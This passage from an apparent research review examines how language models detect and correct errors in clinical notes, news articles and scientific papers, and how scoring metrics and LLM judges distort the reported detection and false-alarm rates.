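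Adding the solved examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection rate from 63% to 83%, but its false alarm rate rose from about 24% to 78%, and its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 53.9%.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift on 300 MEDEC texts. One of two otherwise identical prompts also asked the model to check that the note was complete. This addition raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. With the threshold adjusted so that each prompt produced false alarms on 10% of clean texts, the model caught the same share of errors with either prompt, about half.

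MEDEC is only in English. *MedErrBench* (2026) criticizes the field for relying on a benchmark in one language with few error types, and introduces a benchmark in English, Chinese and Arabic. *MedGuards* (2026), which describes another checking system that uses several models, reports that MedErrBench has 2,506 texts.

### How MEDEC scores a correction

MEDEC doesn't report the share of errors that a model corrected. The correction score is the average of three measures of similarity between the model's sentence and the reference:

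- **ROUGE-1** counts shared words.
- **BERTScore** represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other sentence, and averages the similarities.
- **BLEURT** uses a model trained to predict how people would rate the match.

The usual formula for word overlap is:

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the correction + words in the reference)

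MEDEC's prompt includes an example in which the incorrect text is "Methotrexate is given" and the reference is "Prednisone is given." A model that returned the incorrect text unchanged would match two of the three words and score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The drug name affects the score less in a longer sentence. If the reference were "Prednisone is given daily for the pain and stiffness in her hands", the same sentence with methotrexate would match 11 of 12 words and score 0.92, even though the drug is still wrong.

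The opposite problem arises when a correction is right but worded differently. One text describes a boy with repeated infections and no detectable antibodies. The 17-word reference gives the diagnosis as "Bruton agammaglobulinemia". Several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. Here are three possible answers, counting "X-linked" as one word:

| Answer | Medically right? | Word overlap |
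|---|---|---|
| The reference sentence with "X-linked" instead of "Bruton" | yes | 32 ÷ 34 = 0.94 |
| The original sentence with its wrong diagnosis, "common variable immunodeficiency" | no | 30 ÷ 35 = 0.86 |
| "This is X-linked agammaglobulinemia." | yes | 4 ÷ 21 = 0.19 |

The uncorrected error scores more than four times as high as the short correct answer. BERTScore and BLEURT can partly account for synonyms, but they can also score a wrong drug too highly, since drug names often appear in similar contexts.

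Extra explanation also lowers the score. Claude gave the right diagnosis for this boy in a sentence that closely matched the reference, and then explained its reasoning. If such an explanation adds 40 words that aren't in the reference, the overlap falls from 0.94 to 0.43. This helps explain why Claude ranked first among the models for detection and last for correction. Doctor 1, who also wrote longer corrections than Doctor 2, scored 0.453, below both Doctor 2's 0.712 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.529. Doctor 1's lower score doesn't show that a small model corrects notes better than a doctor.

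The score also covers only cases in which the model offered a correction, so missed errors don't lower it. The same is true of the correction rate over detected errors.

*MedGuards* proposes a measure that accounts for medical facts and terminology. Another option is to have an LLM judge whether two answers mean the same thing, although LLM judges also make mistakes.

### Omissions

Every error in MEDEC is a wrong statement, but a note can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues studied notes of the kind written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors.

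The team made pairs of notes, each consisting of a clean version and a copy with one fact missing, added or altered. The main test has 293 pairs with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes. The checking model received the consultation transcript along with the note.

In the simplest of eight designs, the model gave one yes-or-no answer on whether the transcript supported everything in the note. It flagged 9.6% of the notes that had an omission and 8.9% of the clean notes, so it did little better than guessing.

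For added or altered statements, the team reports a paired score of 0.875. This is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the worse verdict, with ties counting as half. With yes-or-no verdicts, the detection rate D and the false alarm rate F determine this score:

paired score = 0.5 + (D − F) ÷ 2

If the false-alarm rate F is again 8.9%, the detection rate D is about 84% for false additions and alterations. The same checker, given the same question, caught fewer than 10% of omissions. Its d' was about 2.3 for additions and alterations and close to zero for omissions.

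A single detection rate would hide the difference between the two kinds of error. Across all 495 flawed notes, it would be about 40%, which describes neither kind. The rate would also depend on the share of errors that were omissions, even if the checker stayed the same. It would be about 44% if omissions made up 54% of errors, as in one audit, and about 20% if they made up 86.3%.

The wording of the question partly explains the result, because a note that leaves something out can still be fully supported by the transcript. But asking the model to check for completeness as well didn't solve the problem, since it then flagged only 40.3% of the notes with omissions and also flagged 31.8% of the clean ones.

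A reader usually can't find an omission from the note alone. If a patient tells the doctor about an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note doesn't mention it, the note may read exactly like a correct one for a patient with no such allergy. Only the transcript or another record shows that something is missing. MEDEC supplies no transcripts, so its scores don't measure how well models detect omissions.

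Even with the transcript, the model has no false sentence to point to. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contains each one. They did this in two ways:

| Method | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, flagging a note if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt, with room for the model to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

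The first method identifies the missing fact, while the second gives only a score. The first method doesn't detect invented facts, so it needs a separate checker for those. Both methods did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the first method caught none and the second caught four.

Models also differ in how often they miss omissions. A Gemini model with a simple completeness prompt caught about 20% of omissions, with false alarms on at most 3.6% of clean notes.

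These thresholds didn't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the two methods caught 51.7% and 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but they also flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which reviewers found nothing wrong. Some of those may contain omissions the reviewers missed. Even notes written by clinicians are a poor standard. The team compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so it repaired them before using them as clean notes. The team designed the step-by-step method and works for a company that sells evaluation tools.

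### Medical misinformation

The largest study of false statements in hospital notes, by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026), also asked models to check the text. For the study, physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, selected 140 health rumors from online forums, and validated a set of short invented cases. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted the advice.

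According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, the basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. The researchers then repeated each case with prompts that used ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to authority. The summary reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

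Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, reports these acceptance rates:

| Material or prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All material, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Discharge notes | 46% |
| Social media posts | 9% |
| All material, endorsed by a senior doctor | 35% |

Models that had been asked to look for misinformation still accepted nearly half of the fabricated recommendations in discharge notes. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference between notes and posts to the apparent authority of the source, but endorsement by a senior doctor raised acceptance by only about 3 percentage points. The claims themselves also differed. The rumors in the posts circulate widely, so the models' training data may have included text debunking them, whereas physicians invented the recommendations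 for the study. A tester would have to write the same claim as both a note and a post to isolate the effect of the format.

None of these accounts mentions a check of whether the models knew the facts beforehand, so the models could have accepted claims out of ignorance as easily as out of deference. They also don't mention any tests on unaltered notes, which makes one finding hard to interpret. Telling the models that a claim was popular cut acceptance to about one in eight, but it may have made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Models had to accept or reject each claim, and one model that refused to answer in the required format appeared to accept almost nothing.

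Zhou and colleagues tested each model's knowledge before introducing false sentences, which overturned about half of the models' right answers to medical questions. Across 10,932 questions, one false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. They didn't ask the models to check the text, and they scored only the final answer, whether or not the model reported a problem.

Invented exceptions to a medical rule overturned 64.1% of right answers and false thresholds overturned 60.9%, but irrelevant details presented as important overturned only 20.9%. In another version, the prompt gave a true sentence supporting the right answer and a false sentence supporting each wrong option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text. The models changed 18.7% of their right answers to wrong ones, but made up for this by correcting answers they had first got wrong.

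Clinicians reviewed a sample of 89 items with the false sentence added and judged that the original answer was still right in 84.3% of them. In the rest, changing the answer may have been reasonable, even though it counted as a failure.

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) told models to answer health questions from a supplied document. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time without a document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. Like a low score on FaithEval, the 64.5% includes right answers that a model could give only by departing from its instructions. When GPT-4o received both documents, it was right 94.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 81.1% if it came second.

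When Zhou and colleagues gave three models a general warning that the added medical information might be false or misleading, the share of right answers the models abandoned fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more. On a set of especially hard questions, it abandoned 81.5% of its right answers without search and 16.1% with it. A smaller Gemini model still abandoned 40.7% when it could search.

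## Errors in newspaper articles and scientific papers

Physicians invented the bad advice in those discharge notes, and test makers planted most of the errors in the other tests too, because real documents don't come with a list of their mistakes. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out this problem with data taken from research papers: nobody can measure what share of the wrong values a checker catches without knowing which values are wrong. Test makers know where the planted errors are, but a model that finds them may miss the errors people make by accident.

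Researchers at one newspaper publisher found that GPT-5.4 scored 52% on errors planted in the publisher's articles and 17% on errors that the publisher had printed and later corrected.

### From printed corrections to test cases

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, collected 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. They sorted the errors by hand into 11 types.

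| Type of error | Example | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State for Oregon State | 57 |
| Whole phrase | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticized KPMG" | 30 |
| Number | 30 million yen for 35 million | 29 |
| Date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 |
| Wrong characters, same sound | a manager's surname, Honda, in the wrong characters | 23 |
| Related term | sales for operating profit | 18 |
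| Number of digits | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Opposite | a high youth employment rate for youth unemployment | 14 |
| Unit or period | per barrel for per gallon | 11 |
| Other word | "proposed a budget" for "expected to propose" | 9 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" | 4 |

People type Japanese by entering a word's pronunciation, which software converts into characters. The same-sound errors occur when the software picks the wrong characters. Together with wrong units and wrong numbers of digits, they make up 49 of the 234 corrections. The researchers found only one error of these three types among 620 false answers from two collections of language-model mistakes. A test built from language-model mistakes would therefore miss about a fifth of this newspaper's errors.

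The team then imitated seven of the error types by swapping words and numbers in articles from December 2020. A language model suggested replacement names of the same kind. Another program converted people's names to their pronunciation and then back to different characters. The researchers replaced numbers with random ones of the same length and shifted years by up to five. They changed every occurrence of a word so that no article contained both the old and new versions. This produced 1,100 altered test cases, and they added 100 unaltered ones.

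### Scoring by the word

GPT-5.4 had to put markers around the words it considered wrong. The researchers counted precision and recall (the detection rate) in words. The *F1 score* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has 10 wrong words, and a model marks 5 words, 4 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 53%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 60%, but F1 is closer to the lower figure, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

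GPT-5.4's results were close to those in this example, with a precision of 78.7%, a recall of 38.8% and an F1 of 52.0%. Most of the words it marked as errors were errors, but it missed about six in ten of the wrong words.

Models can have similarly low F1 scores for opposite reasons. After one form of extra training, the small model Gemma 4 8B mostly answered that there were no errors. Its precision was 98.3%, but its recall was 7.0% and its F1 was 13.0%. Another small model, Qwen3-Swallow 8B, had an F1 of 15.2% when the researchers asked for faulty sentences instead of words. It found 48.5% of the faulty sentences, but only 9.0% of the sentences it picked were faulty.

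### What a reader can see without outside facts

Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted the planted errors by what a reader needs to spot them. Some can be spotted from the text alone, such as a statement that a chain with 306 stores in 2015 "decreased" to 693 stores in 2019. Others require outside knowledge, such as a description of Donald Trump's longtime private banker as Barack Obama's. A few are hard even for a well-informed reader to spot, like a figure of 31% where the original had 24%.

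Detecting most of the planted errors required outside facts, and GPT-5.4 did much worse on these than on errors that could be detected from the text alone. Wrong units and wrong numbers of digits were an exception because they often produce absurd results. If an article gives the record for the heaviest person as 635 grams, a reader can tell that this is wrong without knowing that the record is 635 kilograms. In a parallel test on articles from Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 70.2% for wrong numbers of digits and 34.0% for wrong dates.

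The swapping program also made some bad test cases. In 30 of them, the new word was as accurate as the old one. Another 75 had odd wording that made the change easy to spot, such as a profit for the months "from April to April".

### The same model on real corrections

Of the 234 printed errors, 147 were in the text of an article and could be fixed by swapping words. On these, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 52.0% to 16.9%, or from 43.8% to 10.6% when measured by sentence.

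The researchers don't give the precision or recall behind the lower scores, and very different combinations of the two could produce them. If GPT-5.4's precision by word was still 78.7%, it found only 9.5% of the wrong words. If it still found 38.8% of them, only 10.8% of the words it marked were wrong, and an editor using it would mostly be checking false alarms.

Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge than planted ones do, and take more complicated forms. Editing probably matters too, because Nikkei's editors read these articles before publication and presumably removed many of the errors that show in the text, the kind GPT-5.4 finds most easily. Sorting the 147 real errors by difficulty, as the team did with the planted ones, would test this explanation. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent false alarms may also have been real errors that the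 newspaper never corrected.

Extra training on planted errors raised Qwen3-Swallow's word-level F1 from 10.9% to 36.2%, but the test errors came from the same swapping program as the training errors. The team ran only GPT-5.4 on the real corrections, so we don't know whether the training would help a newspaper catch real errors.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Real errors aren't always harder to detect than planted ones. In the citation test, GPT-5.1 caught a slightly larger share of the real fabrications than of all the false entries. Test makers can also make planted errors as hard to find as they like.

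For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models caught nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors. That figure depends on how difficult Litvak made the errors as well as on the model's ability. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, which are also the hardest errors to find in clinical notes.

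Litvak spread the errors evenly across types but warns that nobody knows how common each type is in published papers. The same model could therefore catch far fewer than 71% of real errors.

Generated errors can look realistic individually but still differ as a group from the errors people make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model write faulty programs in the style of students. People mistook 83.7% of these programs for real student work and rated their errors as more plausible than real ones. But the model mostly made tidy, single mistakes, while the students' errors were messier.

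A published error can also spread into training data, so a model may have learned the error itself, whereas a false date planted today contradicts what the model learned. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined errors in EU law, internet standards and retracted research. Of 2,082 errors that had been officially corrected in EU law, 95.5% remained uncorrected in a dataset of legal texts. When models clearly gave one version or the other, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. When shown both versions side by side, they picked the corrected one only 53.4% of the time, but this rose to 92.9% when both versions had dates.

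### Finding the error but marking the wrong words

A model can correctly report that a text contains an error but identify the wrong part as the error, as Phi-3 did with many of MEDEC's clinical texts. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,001 questions and answers from a moderated science forum on Reddit. A language model reversed a statement or replaced a term in each answer, and people checked that the result was false but plausible. For example, an altered answer about aging said that cells sometimes copy "your RNA" incorrectly, where the original said "your DNA".

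When asked whether an answer contained an error, GPT-4o reported one in 66% of the false answers. In a second task, every answer contained an error, and GPT-4o correctly marked 47% of the swapped terms. In a third, the error was already marked, and GPT-4o supplied the right term 28% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B shows the gap between reporting errors and locating them most clearly. It reported an error in 90% of the false answers, but also in about 56% of the true ones. It correctly marked only 13% of the swapped terms, where a correct mark required an overlap of at least half. Yet it must have reported an error in at least 79% of the answers with swapped terms, even if those included every false answer it missed. So it often recognized that an answer was false but marked something else when asked to find the error.

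Across the models, 90.6% of the wrong marks did not overlap the error at all, and 61% were unrelated to it in meaning. In the answer about aging, for example, such a mark might fall on "AIDS", which appears in a later sentence. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to mark prominent scientific terms. That explains only some of the wrong marks, because about 21% were technical terms and names, while 35% were general phrases.

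The share of unrelated marks fell only slightly with model size, from 67% for models with 1 billion parameters to 61% for one with 70 billion. The models are all from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Errors planted in research papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested systems that review whole scientific papers. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine learning preprints, each group submitted on a single day in 2026, after the training data of all the models ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three copies with planted errors. Every altered copy contained one error of each type:

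- **Citations:** a false statement about a cited paper, such as calling an upper limit a lower limit.
- **Numbers:** figures that don't agree, such as 140 galaxies in the abstract and 14 in the rest of the paper.
- **Mathematics:** a wrong equation, for example one with a reversed sign.
- **General:** anything from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the results.

The total was 357 errors because one paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. A system counted as detecting an error only if its review identified that particular error. Three language models decided this by majority vote, and doubtful cases were checked again with the full paper.

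The table shows the percentage of errors detected in astrophysics papers, then in machine learning papers. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one contains nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that can run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and sums.

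| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
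| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 / 13.3 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1 / 26.7 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

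Two small open models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers detected fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

As in the newspaper test, the errors that most often require outside facts were the hardest to detect. In astrophysics, citation errors had the lowest detection rates of any type. Skepthical did best on them because it always downloads the cited papers it checks. Claude Code could also download papers but never did. Skepthical lost this advantage in machine learning, probably because the other systems had more built-in knowledge of that literature. Someone with general knowledge of the field could spot 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

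The researchers also graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but their grades didn't always match how hard the errors were to find. For general errors in machine learning, the stronger systems detected 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear and 81% of the blatant. Typos counted as subtle, although models find them more easily than contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

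### Real errors in the clean copies

A clean copy may still contain mistakes from the original paper, since these were new preprints. An error reported in a clean copy could therefore be real or a false alarm.

Automated review often seems to find real errors in scientific papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who had used the tool to review their papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. At ICML, 35.4% of the 733 respondents said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 11.6% of 124 respondents said the same. Authors who got useful reviews may have been more likely to respond. Even so, a test that treated every error reported in such papers as a false alarm would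 count correct reports as mistakes.

Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked the reports on the clean copies. GPT-4.1 first picked out the definite claims of error, leaving out tentative comments. Panels of language models then judged the claims about citations and general problems, while code checked the numbers and Skepthical's mathematics software checked the equations. These checks classified each claim as a real issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

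The researchers define the false positive rate as the share of these reports that are false:

false positive rate = false reports ÷ all reports on the clean copies

The false alarm rate in the citation test had the number of valid references as its denominator, and here the denominator is the number of reports. The two measures can be far apart. Skepthical made 106 reports on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 3 of them were false:

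| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False share of reports | 3 ÷ 106 | 2.8% |
| False reports per clean paper | 3 ÷ 15 | 0.2 |
| Clean papers with a false report | at most 3 ÷ 15 | at most 20% |
| Reports per clean paper, true or false | 106 ÷ 15 | about 7 |

An author deciding whether to believe a particular report needs the first figure, while a conference organizer estimating how many papers will be falsely accused of errors needs the third. Someone who treated every report on a clean paper as false would probably conclude that Skepthical raises a false alarm on nearly every paper. None of these figures can be used in the d' formula, which requires the share of error-free papers that a system reports as wrong.

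With this definition, the rate can also rise while the number of false reports falls. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 made 12 false reports out of 131 (9.2%) with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 (13.0%) with the long prompt. It also detected more of the planted errors with the long prompt, which was therefore better in both respects despite the higher rate.

Most systems had false positive rates below 10%, but reports about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across systems built on leading models, 30% of reports about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports about general problems. Reports about mathematics accounted for half of all false positives in both fields.

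Those two percentages depend on Skepthical's mathematics software, which served as the judge even though Skepthical was one of the systems under test. If the software misread an equation, it could count a correct report from another system as false. The language models on the panels agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error, with correlations of at least 0.90. They agreed much less on whether a report about a general problem in a clean copy was false, with correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58, and no person checked those verdicts.

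Models' reports of errors in ordinary papers mean very little unless someone checks whether the errors are real. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published journal articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every one. The rate of yes answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. The articles can't explain the differences between models, so much of the result must reflect how readily each model answers yes.

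### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Another way to test reviewers is to collect papers with known real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called SPOT, which has 83 papers from 2024 or later containing 91 errors. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The team took the papers from withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. Wrong equations or proofs account for 37 of the errors, and reused or manipulated images for 27.

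The best of the ten models in the main test, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, finding 10.1% of the errors, with 3.1% of its reports correct. The models found different errors each time they read a paper. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four attempts.

SPOT counts every report that doesn't match a known error as false. The two percentages for o3 suggest that it made about 315 reports, of which 19 matched. If a tenth of the other 296 were real errors that nobody had noticed, its precision would be about 15.5% instead of 6.1%. Son and colleagues consider such discoveries highly unlikely, based on case studies with experts, but they advise readers who doubt that the list of errors is complete to rely on the detection rate. Google's survey of authors gives some reason for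 doubt, although it covers unpublished papers and a much newer tool.

Collections of real errors are not random samples either. SPOT can include only errors that someone noticed and the authors admitted, and Nikkei's corrections include only errors that came to the newspaper's attention. Both omit errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a checker would be most useful for finding.

Newer systems do much better on part of SPOT. Jayaram and colleagues used 26 of its mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors in a single reading. Google's tool, which splits a paper into parts and has the same model examine each one closely, found 89.7%. Because the sample of errors is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 38% to 72% for the single reading and 74% to 96% for the tool.

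The researchers list these results next to the 21.1% from 2025, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The older figure covers all types of error, including reused images, and o3 found none of those. Of the errors in equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% in at least one of four attempts. Google's grader also accepted any description equivalent to the known error, while the original grader was stricter about wording. The corrections and retractions are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

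Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the tool raised on these papers, but responses from conference authors give a rough idea. Only 55.8% of those who responded at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

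## How responses are graded

A detection rate depends on the grader as well as the model. SPOT's original grader was stricter than Google's, so it could count a review as a miss when Google's would count the same review as a detection.

### One hedged answer, three kinds of grader

Suppose an article says that Abdulrazak Gurnah won the Nobel Prize in 2019, when he won it in 2021. A model answers, "Gurnah won the prize in 2019, although other sources give a different year."

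| Grader | Error detected? | Error corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, searching for "factual errors" and "2021" | no | no |
| LLM judge that accepts a report in any words | probably yes | no |
| LLM judge that requires the model itself to dispute the claim | probably no | no |
| Human reviewer | depends on the instructions | no |

A human reviewer can see that the response warned the user about the year but also stated the wrong year as fact. Two careful reviewers could disagree on whether that counts as detection unless their instructions cover hedges. If 30 of 100 responses clearly reported an error and another 20 hedged like this one, the detection rate would be 30% without the hedges and 50% with them. RGB's two detection scores, ED and ED*, differ in the same way.

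If the model had written "although other sources give 2021", the answer would pass RGB's search for the right year but would not count as detecting the error.

Hedging can also mislead an LLM judge about whether an answer is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had marked correct. On one set of answers, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% without the phrases and 47.8% with them, while the larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%. The phrases did not sway human graders. Newer judges still have some of this bias. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The researchers had already dropped 147 answers that GPT-5 mini first rejected and a recheck accepted,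 which probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

The judge's instructions can matter even more. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven LLM judges with human labels on 900 answers to general questions. Under one prompt, judges had to reject anything that the short reference answer didn't support. Under another, they had to reject only contradictions and false claims, so true extra details were acceptable. On 300 answers from Mistral 7B, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 with the first prompt, including 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had accepted. With the second prompt, it rejected 40 of those 147. A response that corrects Gurnah's year and adds a true detail about the prize could fail under a prompt like the first.

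### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

An LLM judge usually receives a question, a response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when the reference contradicts their own knowledge. They took about 3,450 questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. Each question had one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and thirteen judges graded both responses against both references.

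In one example, the question is about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer is Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The response is also Bing Russell, so a judge that follows the reference should accept it. The judge rejected it and gave Shere Khan as the right answer.

The table gives results for four of the judges on science questions whose reference answers the team had replaced with random answers of the same type. All figures are percentages.

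| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the response that matched the false reference | Rejected the true response, as the false reference required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o failed by rejecting nearly everything, and Qwen by accepting the true response, which contradicted the reference, 77% of the time.

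Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to the judges' prior knowledge. In a separate test, they used each judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, and the judges lost almost no accuracy. Judges also lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person, and less for facts that change quickly. The researchers conclude that the weakness persists in more capable judges. This is true of larger models, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

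GPT-4o lost 48.7 points on the science questions with random replacements. Telling it to rely only on the reference cut the loss to 34.1 points, while worked examples made little difference (49.2). Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts left it at 65.4. But with plausible replacements, reasoning cut the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8, and voting cut it to 11.8. Models trained to reason did better with random replacements than these prompting results would suggest. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 85.2%, and the ordinary version scored 49.3%.

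In most tests built on false documents, the reference answer is true, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead usually grades correctly. Such a judge is unreliable when the expected answer is false, as in FaithEval's counterfactual task, or when its own knowledge is wrong. For example, a judge that has 2019 as the year of Gurnah's Nobel Prize may reject a correction to 2021.

Without an answer key, the judge must rely on its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as the tested model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When models judged answers without a key, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

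Suppose a model offers 20 wrong corrections, and the judge is also wrong about 10 of those facts. If the two give the same wrong answer for 60% of those 10, the judge will approve 6 wrong corrections. Open-ended answers can differ in more ways than multiple-choice ones, so the real number might be lower.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Panels like the one that judged reports on clean scientific papers can therefore agree on a wrong verdict.

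### Reports made for the wrong reason

A model can object to a faulty document without finding the fault. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used technical standards for the internet to separate the two. Each item is an answer that cites a standard as current on a given date, and a model has to check it. In 48 of the answers, the planted fault is that a newer standard had already replaced the cited one. Each faulty answer has three correct counterparts:

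- one that cites the newer standard
- one that cites the old standard, but for a date before its replacement existed
- one that cites a different old standard, which a later one updated without replacing

A catch counts only if the model names the cited standard and says that another has replaced it. A model that calls the citation a "content error" gets no credit.

Detection rates can depend heavily on whether a response must give the right reason for its objection. In a pilot with 24 faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the citation, without any text from the standards. It objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for 11, so its detection rate was 100% if any objection counted and 46% if the reason had to be right. In the main test, Gemini also received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. It objected to 43 of 48 faults and gave the right reason for all 43.

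The rule also affects false alarms. In the main test, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard, but never because it thought the standard was out of date. Its d' is about 1.3 if all objections count, and about 3.5 if only objections about whether a standard was current count. The second figure better describes the skill under test, but a user would still have to read the 22 irrelevant objections. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions prompted these objections.

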